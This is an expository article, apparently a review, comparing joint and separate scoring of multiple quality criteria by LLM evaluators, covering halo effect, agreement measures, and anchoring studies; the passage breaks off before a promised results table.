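# Scoring several quality criteria in one prompt or in separate prompts when a language model evaluates text

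## Two ways to ask a language model for several scores

An LLM evaluator, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model prompted to judge the quality of a text. The prompt contains the text, a description of the quality to judge, and any material the text depends on, such as the news article behind a summary or the earlier turns of a conversation. The reply contains a score, usually on a short scale such as 1 to 5. Researchers use LLM evaluators to replace human raters, who are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

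Language models often judge a text on several criteria. The prompt writer can request all the scores in one call (joint scoring) or make a separate call for each criterion (separate scoring). The choice can affect how strongly the scores for different criteria rise and fall together, how well they match human ratings, how stable they are and how much they cost.

People rate texts on several criteria because a text can succeed on one and fail on another. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) includes two machine-written summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One gets the facts right but reads badly, at one point repeating the word "camera" three times. Experts gave it 5.0 for consistency with the article and 1.7 for fluency. The other reads smoothly but muddles the facts, and it got 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. The two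 summaries average about 3.6 and 3.3 over the four criteria the experts scored. A single grade would make them look alike, although one needs better wording and the other needs its facts corrected.

A single grade also depends on how the rater weighs the criteria. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had people rate chatbot replies on five specific qualities and on overall quality, then fitted a regression for each rater to predict the overall grade from the five ratings. One rater's overall grades depended heavily on naturalness, and another's on whether the reply used a fact supplied with the conversation. Some measurements can't be calculated from an overall grade because they need a score for each criterion. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on each of a user's four preferences, and reported the lowest of the four scores and the share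 of replies that scored at least 3 on all of them.

### One summary in both formats

*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) includes an example summary of a football article. The article is about Andros Townsend, whom Tottenham brought on for the last seven minutes of a 0-0 draw, and Paul Merson, who was feuding with him. The summary wrongly names Merson as the substitute, reports a goal that was never scored, and ends with an invitation to click for Arsenal news. Three experts' scores for it averaged 1.67 for relevance, 1.00 for consistency, 3.00 for fluency and 1.33 for coherence.

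A joint prompt for this summary needs only a few lines:

```
Rate this summary of a news article on four criteria:
relevance, consistency, fluency, coherence.
Score each criterion from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).
```

Article: [full text]
Summary: [full text]
```

The reply then has four labelled lines:

```
Relevance: [score]
Consistency: [score]
Fluency: [score]
Coherence: [score]
```

Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a prompt of this form, and it returned 2 on all four criteria, followed by an overall score of 2 that they had not requested. When they added a definition of each criterion, the scores became 2, 1, 2 and 1, in the order above, which are closer to the experts' scores on consistency and coherence.

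Separate scoring splits the same job into four calls. Every prompt has the frame below, and only the criterion and its definition change:

```
Rate this summary of a news article on [criterion], 1 (worst) to 5 (best).
[Criterion] means [definition].

Article: [full text]
Summary: [full text]
```

| Call | Criterion | Definition to insert | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevance | the summary keeps the important content of the article and leaves out the rest | one score |
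| 2 | Consistency | the article supports every statement in the summary | one score |
| 3 | Fluency | each sentence, taken singly, is grammatical and well written | one score |
| 4 | Coherence | the sentences together form an organised whole | one score |

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) prints four short prompts of this kind for the same four criteria. No call contains the score from another call, but the article and summary go to the model four times.

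Asking for one overall score differs from both formats, even when the prompt lists many criteria. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) gives a GPT-4 prompt that mentions harmlessness, helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but requests only one overall score from 1 to 10 for each of two competing answers. Readers can't tell from these scores how either answer did on accuracy. If a reply includes an "overall quality" score alongside scores for specific criteria, that is joint scoring, because each criterion still gets its own score.

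### Where the formats came from

Both formats emerged in the spring of 2023. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate prompt for each criterion. Each prompt contains an instruction to rate the text "on one metric", a definition of that metric and a list of steps for judging it. To generate the steps, Liu and colleagues first gave the model the task and the definition and let it continue from the words "Evaluation Steps", a procedure they call automatic chain of thought. The prompt ends with a form that has one blank, for a number only.

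Liu and colleagues noticed that models tend to favour one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, and rarely use decimals even on request, so many texts end up tied. To spread the scores out, they weighted every possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model assigns to it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

GPT-4 did not expose these probabilities at the time, so they sampled 20 replies per text and used the frequency of each score instead. Twelve 3s and eight 2s, for example, give a score of 2.6.

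Gao and colleagues instead requested four scores at a time, to keep their prompts as close as possible to the instructions that human raters had received. Lin and Chen (2023), in *LLM-Eval*, requested several scores at once for efficiency. They objected to methods such as G-Eval that need several prompts or a complicated scoring function. Their prompt contains a schema in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data, with a named slot and a permitted range for each criterion, followed by the conversation and the reply to be judged. In their example, a single call scores a chatbot reply about giving a cat a little cream at 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. On one dataset they requested eleven scores per call, including one for overall quality, but they compared only the overall score with human ratings, so that test doesn't show how good the other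 ten were.

Asking for only a number, as G-Eval does, turned out to be a weakness. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) kept one criterion per prompt but varied how the model had to answer. In their analyse-then-rate version, the model first writes "Analysis:" and a concise assessment of the text against the criterion, then "Rating:" and a number. Because a language model produces text from left to right, the rating can depend on the analysis. With ChatGPT as the evaluator, the correlation with human coherence ratings of summaries rose from 0.450 under G-Eval's design to 0.635 under analyse-then-rate.

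The gain may not come from the analysis itself. When Chiang and Lee asked for the number first and the explanation after it, coherence still reached 0.557, and relevance was higher than with the analysis first (0.509 against 0.444), even though the explanation came too late to influence the number. They guess that a model which has to explain its rating picks one that is easier to defend. They found neither order clearly better and advised only that the evaluator should always explain its rating. They also found that the fluency prompt released with G-Eval used a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters had used 1 to 5. All of these experiments used separate prompts, so they can inform how to write a separate prompt but don't show whether to use separate prompts or a combined one.

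Comparing published figures can't settle whether to score criteria together or separately, because the studies also differ in other ways. Gao and colleagues took one reply per summary, and their basic prompt didn't define the criteria. Liu and colleagues included definitions and evaluation steps and, with GPT-4, took 20 samples. Lin and Chen mostly used an early Claude model, and they evaluated dialogue. If one study's scores match human ratings better than another's, the number of criteria per prompt is only one possible explanation. A fair test would keep the model, the texts and the wording of the criteria the same and change only the number of criteria per prompt.

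The models in these papers are long out of date, but both formats are still in use. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both formats with three recent low-priced models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on samples from seven benchmarks. In one set of runs, the model judged one criterion at a time, which is the default in their open-source grading software. In the other, it read the full list of criteria and returned a verdict on each. They treat the one-criterion runs as primary, citing research on the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the specific scores. Their paper also covers "decision models", a newer kind of evaluator that writes no text and returns only probabilities over the permitted answers. These models take every criterion for a text in one request.

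### The texts that people have already rated

Researchers test an evaluator by comparing its scores with existing human ratings of the same texts. For summaries, they usually use SummEval. To build it, Fabbri and colleagues drew 100 articles at random from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories, and took 16 summaries of each, written by different summarisation models. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table above paraphrases their definitions of these criteria but leaves out the instruction to mark a summary down on relevance for repeating itself. Every rater scored all four criteria, so the human ratings also come from something like joint scoring.

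A study's choice of raters matters. Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and found a correlation close to zero between crowd workers and experts. The crowd workers' scores also varied little across criteria, even where the experts saw clear differences. Gao and colleagues compare ChatGPT with the experts.

For dialogue, evaluator papers lean on two sets from Mehri and Eskenazi's USR work. Each starts from 60 conversations: one set comes from Topical-Chat, where speakers chat around a supplied fact, and the other from PersonaChat, where they play a supplied persona. Topical-Chat has six candidate replies per conversation and PersonaChat five, which makes 360 and 300 replies. The raters were dialogue researchers, three to a reply, and they answered six questions:

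- Is the reply understandable? (0 or 1)
- Does it sound natural? (1 to 3)
- Does it validly continue the conversation? (1 to 3)
- Is it interesting or dull? (1 to 3)
- Does it use the supplied fact? (0 or 1)
- How good is it overall, given the answers to the other questions? (1 to 5)

Later papers, including Chiang and Lee's, often keep only the middle four and rename them naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. In this literature, "coherence" can therefore mean either how well the sentences of a summary fit together or whether a Topical-Chat reply follows from what came before.

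Mehri and Eskenazi's other dataset, FED, comes from *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020). It has eighteen specific qualities, which *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (2023) lists. Eight apply to a single reply, including specificity, correctness and fluency. Ten apply to a whole conversation, including topic depth, inquisitiveness and how well the system recovers from errors. Raters also gave an overall grade at each level. Several of the qualities are similar, such as interestingness and engagingness, so their scores should correlate to some extent.

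### Measuring agreement

The studies measure agreement in several ways, and the same scores can look excellent on one measure and useless on another. For example, if people give three summaries 1, 2 and 3, and an evaluator gives them 3, 4 and 5, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the evaluator never gives a summary the same score as people do.

**Pearson correlation** ($r$) measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 1, because the evaluator's scores are always exactly two points too high and a constant shift doesn't change the correlation. The cross-criterion correlation is the Pearson correlation between one evaluator's scores for two different criteria. Spearman correlation, which many of the papers report, is Pearson correlation computed on ranks.

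**Kendall correlation** ($\tau$) depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of texts that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs when there are no ties. In the example it is again 1. If the evaluator had swapped the top two summaries, two pairs would agree and one would not, giving (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this inflates $\tau$ for evaluators that give only whole numbers. When they removed the probability weighting from G-Eval with GPT-4, average $\tau$ on SummEval rose from 0.418 to 0.446 while Spearman correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.502.

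**Exact accuracy** is the share of texts on which the evaluator's score equals the human one. In the example it is zero. It can also be high when the scores don't depend on the text. On one dataset in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, a predictor that always gave the same answer reached 60.0%, higher than all three LLM judges in the separate runs.

**Weighted kappa** corrects for that kind of luck. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that would arise if the two raters kept their usual mix of scores but assigned them to texts at random. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance, so a miss by two points costs four times as much as a miss by one:

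$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed squared disagreement}}{\text{squared disagreement expected by chance}}$$

In the example, the observed value is 4 and the chance value is 5.33, so kappa is 0.25. A predictor that always gives the same score has a kappa of zero, as long as the human scores vary. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score surgeons' spoken advice to trainees on six criteria. Its kappa with human raters ranged from 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for actionability. Kappa between two human raters ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. The paper follows the convention that 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

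**Krippendorff's alpha** follows the same logic but works for any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. Its chance value is calculated from all raters' scores pooled together, so a rater who is consistently too generous lowers alpha more than kappa. In the example, the chance value drops to 4, equal to the observed disagreement, and alpha is 0. Researchers mostly use alpha to check human raters against one another. On SummEval, it was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts in their first round. The experts then reviewed the scores they disagreed on most, with access to one another's ratings, and alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues concede that seeing those ratings may have pulled the experts towards the average.

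Every correlation also depends on which scores go into it. Chiang and Lee describe two options for SummEval. A dataset-level correlation uses all 1,600 summaries at once. A document-level correlation is calculated across the 16 summaries of each article, then averaged over the 100 articles. Gao and colleagues add a system-level correlation, which they calculate from each summarisation model's average scores. Averaging removes much of the noise, so system-level correlations tend to be far higher. For ChatGPT's relevance scores, the Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.445 at dataset level, 0.433 at document level and 0.901 at system level.

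## When correlation between criteria is an error

Even a perfect evaluator would return correlated scores for criteria such as fluency and coherence, because these qualities often occur together. A good summarisation model tends to write grammatical sentences, order them sensibly and get the facts right, while a bad one tends to fail at all three. The definitions of criteria also overlap. For example, repetition lowers a summary's relevance score in SummEval, and it also makes the summary read badly.

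A simple model shows why the raw correlation can't reveal a fault. Suppose an evaluator's score for text $i$ on criterion $c$ is a sum of four parts:

$$x_{ic} = q_i + s_{ic} + h_i + e_{ic}$$

Here $q_i$ is the general quality of the text, and $s_{ic}$ is how much better or worse it is on this criterion than its general quality suggests. The evaluator contributes $h_i$, a misjudgement of the whole text that spills into every criterion, and $e_{ic}$, random error. If the parts are independent and equally variable on each criterion, the cross-criterion correlation is

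$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_h^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

General quality and misjudgement enter this formula in the same way, so a correlation of 0.9 could come from a careful evaluator reading texts that range from awful to excellent, or from a careless one reading texts of similar quality. Random error lowers the correlation, so an evaluator can also appear to distinguish between the criteria only because its scores are noisy.

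### The halo effect

The misjudgement term is the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920 in raters who thought of a person as generally good or generally inferior. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge of 137 aviation cadets, whose ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. The correlation with physique is the most suspicious, because there is little reason to expect clever cadets to be so much fitter. The correlation with character is harder to interpret without knowing how strongly the two traits are actually correlated.

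Cooper (1981), in *Ubiquitous Halo*, separated true halo from illusory halo, the part of the correlation that raters add. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, defined true halo as the actual correlation between the qualities. They found no relationship between true halo and halo error, so the actual correlation between two qualities doesn't predict how much halo a rater will add.

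Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, repeat Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) distinction between a weak and a strong interpretation of how a general impression affects ratings. On the weak interpretation, the impression fills gaps where the evidence about a trait is ambiguous. On the strong one, it changes the rating even though the rater has all the information needed to judge the trait independently. An LLM evaluator with the full article in its prompt would show the strong effect if clumsy prose lowered its consistency score. Only an experiment can establish this, for instance by making the prose worse without changing the facts.

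Only some of the old rating errors should depend on the format. According to Saal and colleagues, Stockford and Bissell reported in 1949 that correlations between traits varied with the distance between them on the rating form. A joint prompt is similar, since all the scores share one reply. But Newcomb had described a "logical error" in 1931, in which raters presume that certain behaviours go together. A rater who believes that good writers check their facts can apply that belief just as easily on separate forms.

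Psychologists never agreed on how to measure halo. Saal and colleagues found four methods in the articles they reviewed:

- correlations between the ratings for different traits
- factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying scores that could account for all the ratings
- the spread of one person's ratings across traits, where a small spread suggests halo
- the interaction between rater and person in an analysis of variance, meaning a tendency of one rater to favour particular people

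Fox, Bizman and Herrmann (1983), in *The Halo Effect*, asked 125 Israeli managers to rate outstanding and poor superiors, colleagues and subordinates on seven dimensions, and found that who was being rated affected the methods of measuring halo differently. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a critical review, proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had separated true halo from illusory halo.

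*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* points out that halo, the influence of a general impression on specific ratings, can make those ratings more valid when the impression is a good guide to the specific qualities. For example, if an evaluator judges relevance poorly but tells strong summaries from weak ones well, its relevance scores may match human ratings better with some halo than without. Low correlation between criteria is therefore a poor goal in itself.

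### Estimating the excess

Comparing the evaluator's scores with human ratings of the same texts gives a rough estimate of the excess correlation. If the evaluator's fluency and consistency scores correlate at 0.8 and the human ones at 0.4, some of the evaluator's correlation is probably error. But the human correlations also differ from the true ones, because random error lowers them and the halo effect raises them. The halo effect is a particular risk when raters score the criteria together, as they did for SummEval.

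Experiments with staged performances suggest that this is a serious problem. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes that differed widely in the true correlation between the performers' qualities. The ratings reflected these differences only weakly, and only extreme differences reliably changed the observed correlation. *Under What Conditions Are Observed Intercorrelations Greater Or Smaller Than True Intercorrelations?*, a similar study with 145 participants, starts from the finding that ratings sometimes correlate more strongly than the underlying qualities and sometimes less strongly.

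The other way is to remove the effect of overall quality from the scores and correlate what remains. This idea is old, and *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* describes a common technical view of halo as excessive partial correlation. Partial correlation is the correlation that remains when something else is held fixed. In an invented example, two evaluators, A and B, each score four summaries from 0 to 100. A panel of other raters judges each summary's overall quality.

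| Summary | Overall quality | A: coherence | A: consistency | B: coherence | B: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 66 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 74 |

The raw correlation between coherence and consistency is exactly 0.80 for both evaluators. Subtracting overall quality from every score leaves these residuals:

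| Summary | A: coherence | A: consistency | B: coherence | B: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 | +20 | +28 |
| 2 | −10 | −10 | −20 | −28 |
| 3 | +10 | −10 | +20 | −4 |
| 4 | −10 | +10 | −20 | +4 |

An evaluator's residual correlation is the sum of the products of its two residuals for each summary, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. A's products are 100, 100, −100 and −100, which add up to 0, so its residual correlation is 0. B's products are 560, 560, −80 and −80, which add up to 960. Both of B's sums of squares are 1,600, so its residual correlation is 960/1,600, or 0.60. B scores summary 1 higher than the panel does, and summary 2 lower, on both criteria.

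The result depends heavily on where the overall quality score comes from. If it were the average of B's own two scores, each pair of residuals would be equal and opposite, and the correlation would be −1 whatever B had done. With $k$ criteria and no halo, subtracting the evaluator's own average produces an expected correlation of about $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.25 for five criteria. Using a panel's score avoids this, but if B is right about summary 1 and the panel is wrong, B's better judgement counts as halo. Subtracting overall quality also doesn't remove overlap between particular criteria. Coherence and fluency may share something that consistency doesn't, and that will look like halo even in a perfect evaluator.

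### Human ratings collected together and separately

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tried both formats with human raters. The raters judged sentences that three systems had generated from structured facts, known as a meaning representation. For the first 100 outputs of each system, three crowd workers rated each output on informativeness (does it give all the useful information?), naturalness (could a native speaker have produced it?) and overall quality. In one setup, workers rated all three criteria in a single task. In the other, each criterion had its own task.

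They repeated this with three rating methods. The first was an ordinary six-point scale. In magnitude estimation, workers scored a sentence relative to a reference sentence with a fixed number, doubling the number for a sentence that seemed twice as good. RankME, their own method, added a ranking of the competing sentences against one another. The correlations changed as follows, with the single task before each arrow and separate tasks after it:

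| Pair of criteria | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 → −0.01 | 0.44 → −0.03 | 0.28 → −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 → −0.18 | 0.03 → −0.07 | 0.09 → −0.08 |

Novikova and colleagues conclude that collecting ratings for each criterion separately can minimise correlation between criteria, but this holds only for naturalness and quality. The correlation between informativeness and quality rose with all three methods, and naturalness and informativeness were barely correlated to begin with.

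The setups differed in what workers saw as well as in the number of criteria. Workers who rated naturalness separately didn't see the meaning representation, but those who rated informativeness or quality did. Novikova and colleagues suspect that this is why informativeness and quality remained so closely related. It could also explain part of the drop for naturalness. A correlation of zero between naturalness and quality looks too low, since the quality question explicitly asked about grammar and fluency. Workers in the separate quality task may have mostly judged whether the facts were right.

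The single-task scores still show good evidence of halo. With the six-point scale, agreement between workers, measured by intra-class correlation (1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. Workers hardly agreed on which sentences were natural or good, so the 0.54 correlation must come mainly from each worker giving similar scores to both. Separate tasks raised agreement in eight of the nine combinations of criterion and method, for example from 0.10 to 0.68 for quality with RankME. The exception was informativeness on the six-point scale, where agreement fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

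*Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes a competition for such systems. The organisers then used RankME with separate tasks for naturalness and quality, again hiding the meaning representation from the naturalness raters. A different system won on each criterion. Template-based systems came last on naturalness, but no type of system clearly dominated on quality. The organisers had no joint ratings for comparison, so the result shows only that people can distinguish the two criteria when they rate them separately.

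### Twelve essay judges

The most thorough attempt to measure halo in LLM evaluators is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit of essay scoring. Sunkavalli had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five official competencies. Each model scored every essay three times. A single call returned all five scores in a JSON reply limited to 100 tokens, which left no room for the model to write out its reasoning first.

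The audit uses a more elaborate version of the subtraction above, many-facet Rasch measurement. For essay $n$, judge $j$, competency $d$ and repetition $r$, the model gives the odds of a score in category $k$ rather than the one below it:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

The term $\theta_n$ is the essay's overall level, estimated from all the raters' scores together. The other terms adjust for the judge's severity, the difficulty of the competency, the repetition and the step between score categories. Residual halo is the correlation between the parts of a judge's scores that this model does not predict, averaged over all pairs of competencies.

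The mean residual halo of the LLM judges was 0.264, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The human baseline was 0.148, pooled from trained raters of two sets of English essays, sets 7 and 8 of the public ASAP collection. The two sets differed widely, however, with residual halo between 0.00 and 0.07 for the raters of set 7 and 0.26 for those of set 8. The human and LLM figures also came from different essays, languages and scoring guides.

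Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the traits of the ASAP essays and analysed them together with the human raters. The direction reversed:

| Essay set | Judges: range | Judges: median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats this as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved, partly because the check was added after the original result was known.

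The human raters had residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the LLMs. A likely reason is that 11 LLM judges outnumber two humans, so the estimate of each essay's overall level moves towards the LLMs' scores. When a human disagrees with that consensus about a whole essay, the disagreement appears in every trait and counts as halo. Raw correlations between traits would have been no more useful, since on the ENEM essays they ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the LLM judges and the human scores were in the middle at 0.64.

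These results don't compare the two formats. The ASAP check also used joint scoring, since 7,700 calls for 700 essays and 11 judges is one call per essay per judge. But Sunkavalli also compared the formats directly by having six of the cheaper models score 125 of the ENEM essays with a separate call for each competency. Residual halo fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

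That is probably the clearest evidence in the audit that joint scoring adds correlation, though it was exploratory and small. It doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate. The main runs used a temperature of 0.7, which makes replies vary randomly. If the separate calls used the same temperature, each score varied randomly on its own, which alone would lower the correlation somewhat.

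### Five criteria that behave almost like one

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher correlations on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. An LLM judge compares a chatbot's answer with a fixed baseline model's. Feuer and colleagues asked the judge to give, in one reply, verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, each with a brief justification, and then an overall verdict. Every verdict used a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The prompt told the judge not to mix criteria.

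The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The Spearman correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because five supposedly different scores carry little more information than one.

These correlations aren't compared with human ratings or adjusted for overall quality, so they don't show how much of the collapse is error. The chatbots in this test ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to a 2023 version of GPT-4, and almost any sensible criterion would put those two in the same order. The prompt also builds in some overlap, because its descriptions of correctness and conciseness both include the remark that short answers typically score higher, and its definition of correctness includes following instructions about style. Still, the reason to ask for five verdicts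 is to find answers that are strong on one criterion and weak on another, and correlations this high leave little room for them.

If a general impression drove both the scores on the five criteria and the overall verdict, the scores should predict the verdict well. They accounted for about 74% of the variation in the verdict for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10 to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode, even when the analysis allowed for interactions between criteria. DeepSeek's final preference therefore depended mostly on something other than the scores it had just given.

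Feuer and colleagues also scored correctness, conciseness and style in separate prompts. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed largely the same, and they conclude that the failures they found don't come from scoring everything at once. They don't report the correlations between criteria for the separate runs, so their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The stable rankings suggest that criteria which ranked the chatbots similarly in the joint prompt would also do so in separate prompts. They are much weaker evidence about individual answers, because a joint prompt could pull one answer's scores together without changing how the chatbots rank on average.

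## How one score influences the next in a joint prompt

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the reply and repeats the step.

Suppose a joint prompt asks a model to score a summary of an article for coherence and then consistency, and the software picks a coherence score of 2. "Coherence: 2" is then part of the model's input when it scores consistency. If the software had picked 4, the probabilities for the consistency score might have been different, even with the same article and summary.

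In symbols, let $x$ be the text with its supporting material and $s_i$ the score on the $i$-th criterion. The two formats draw that score from different distributions:

$$\text{joint: } p(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) \qquad \text{separate: } p(s_i \mid x)$$

This notation leaves out the instructions, which also differ between joint and separate prompts. A joint prompt lists all the criteria, so even its first score can differ from the score a separate prompt would give for the same criterion. Comparing the two formats therefore measures the combined effect of the longer instructions and the earlier scores.

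### Correlation between texts and within a text

If an evaluator scores every text many times, the law of total covariance splits the relationship between two scores into two parts. (Dividing covariance by the two standard deviations gives correlation.)

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S_1, S_2) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(E[S_1 \mid X],\, E[S_2 \mid X]\big)}_{\text{between texts}} + \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(S_1, S_2 \mid X)\big]}_{\text{within a text}}$$

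The between-text part is positive if texts with a high average coherence score also tend to have a high average consistency score. The within-text part compares replies about the same text, and is positive if replies with an unusually high coherence score for that text also tend to have an unusually high consistency score.

Separate sampled calls make the within-text part zero, because neither score is in the context when the model generates the other. They don't remove the between-text part, which includes real differences in quality and any misjudgement of a text that the model repeats in every call.

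Suppose a model is undecided about one summary and gives it a high coherence score half the time. In a joint prompt, it gives a high consistency score in 80% of replies after a high coherence score and in 20% after a low one. Both scores are high in 40% of replies, both are low in 40%, and they differ in the other 20%, so their correlation is 0.6. Consistency is still high half the time overall (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). If separate calls also give each score a high value half the time, the averages stay the same, but the correlation across replies for this summary falls to zero.

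At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated calls give almost the same reply and the within-text part is close to zero in both formats. An earlier score can still raise the correlation, but the increase now appears between texts. In this invented example, the consistency score moves one point towards the coherence score whenever the two would otherwise differ:

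| Summary | Coherence | Consistency, separate call | Consistency, after coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation rises from 0 to 0.71, without any randomness.

With sampling, an earlier score can affect both the between-text and within-text parts, since a text's average consistency score also depends on which coherence scores came before it. The temperature therefore matters when comparing joint and separate prompts. Rao and Callison-Burch ran two of their LLM judges at temperature 0, but GPT-5.6 Luna only runs at 1.0. As a result, separate calls would remove a within-text part for Luna that the other two judges hardly have.

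Researchers can measure the within-text part by collecting several joint replies per text, subtracting each criterion's average for that text from its scores, and correlating the results across criteria. Averaging ten independent joint replies reduces the within-text covariance to a tenth of a single reply's but doesn't change the between-text part.

### The GPT-4 result from 2024

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, used SummEval to examine whether one score influences the next. GPT-4 scored each summary from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. Stureborg and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which a judgement shifts towards a number already seen,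 and they advise asking for only one criterion per reply. Rao and Callison-Burch cite the paper to support scoring one criterion per run in their own work.

The 0.979 correlation doesn't establish anchoring, because Stureborg and colleagues don't report how strongly coherence and consistency correlated when GPT-4 scored them separately. If that correlation was also above 0.9, the earlier score explains very little. They did run prompts with a single criterion, but their appendix reports how well individual scores from the two formats agree, not how the two criteria correlated. They also plot the consistency scores that followed a coherence score above or below 5. The two distributions are far apart, but any strong correlation would produce that gap.

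The human correlation is also lower than it might be, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and noisy scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with other scores. GPT-4 gave low consistency scores far more often, so it disagreed with the experts about the facts. This disagreement could have the same cause as the high correlation, or it could be a separate fault.

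Their second experiment is better evidence because every prompt was joint. GPT-3.5 again gave all four scores in one reply, but coherence moved from first place to fourth. Its agreement with the experts on coherence, measured by Kendall correlation, changed as follows:

| Place of coherence in the reply | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| First | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.391 |
| Third | 0.359 |
| Fourth | 0.368 |

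Agreement was lower when other scores came first, which is consistent with anchoring. But the drop from first to last is only 0.032, the decline isn't steady, and the table has no margins of error. The experiment changed only the position of coherence, so it doesn't show whether fluency or relevance would be affected in the same way.

Both models date from the first half of 2023. The prompt asked for the score before the rationale, so they couldn't write anything about a summary's facts before scoring its consistency. I expect an earlier score to matter most in that situation, but these experiments don't test this.

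### Putting an earlier score into the prompt

A more controlled way to study anchoring is to choose the earlier score at random. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, did this with eight judges in August 2026. They used 20 answers of middling quality, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The judges gave each answer one overall score from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

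- The baseline prompt contained the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- The revision prompt added a note that the answer was a revision.
- The prior-score prompt added the revision note, an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

Each judge scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, which produced 185,271 valid responses. The prior score was random, so it carried no information about the answer, and a judge unaffected by it would give the same average score in every condition. The table compares the prior-score prompt with the baseline. The intervals come from resampling the 20 answers.

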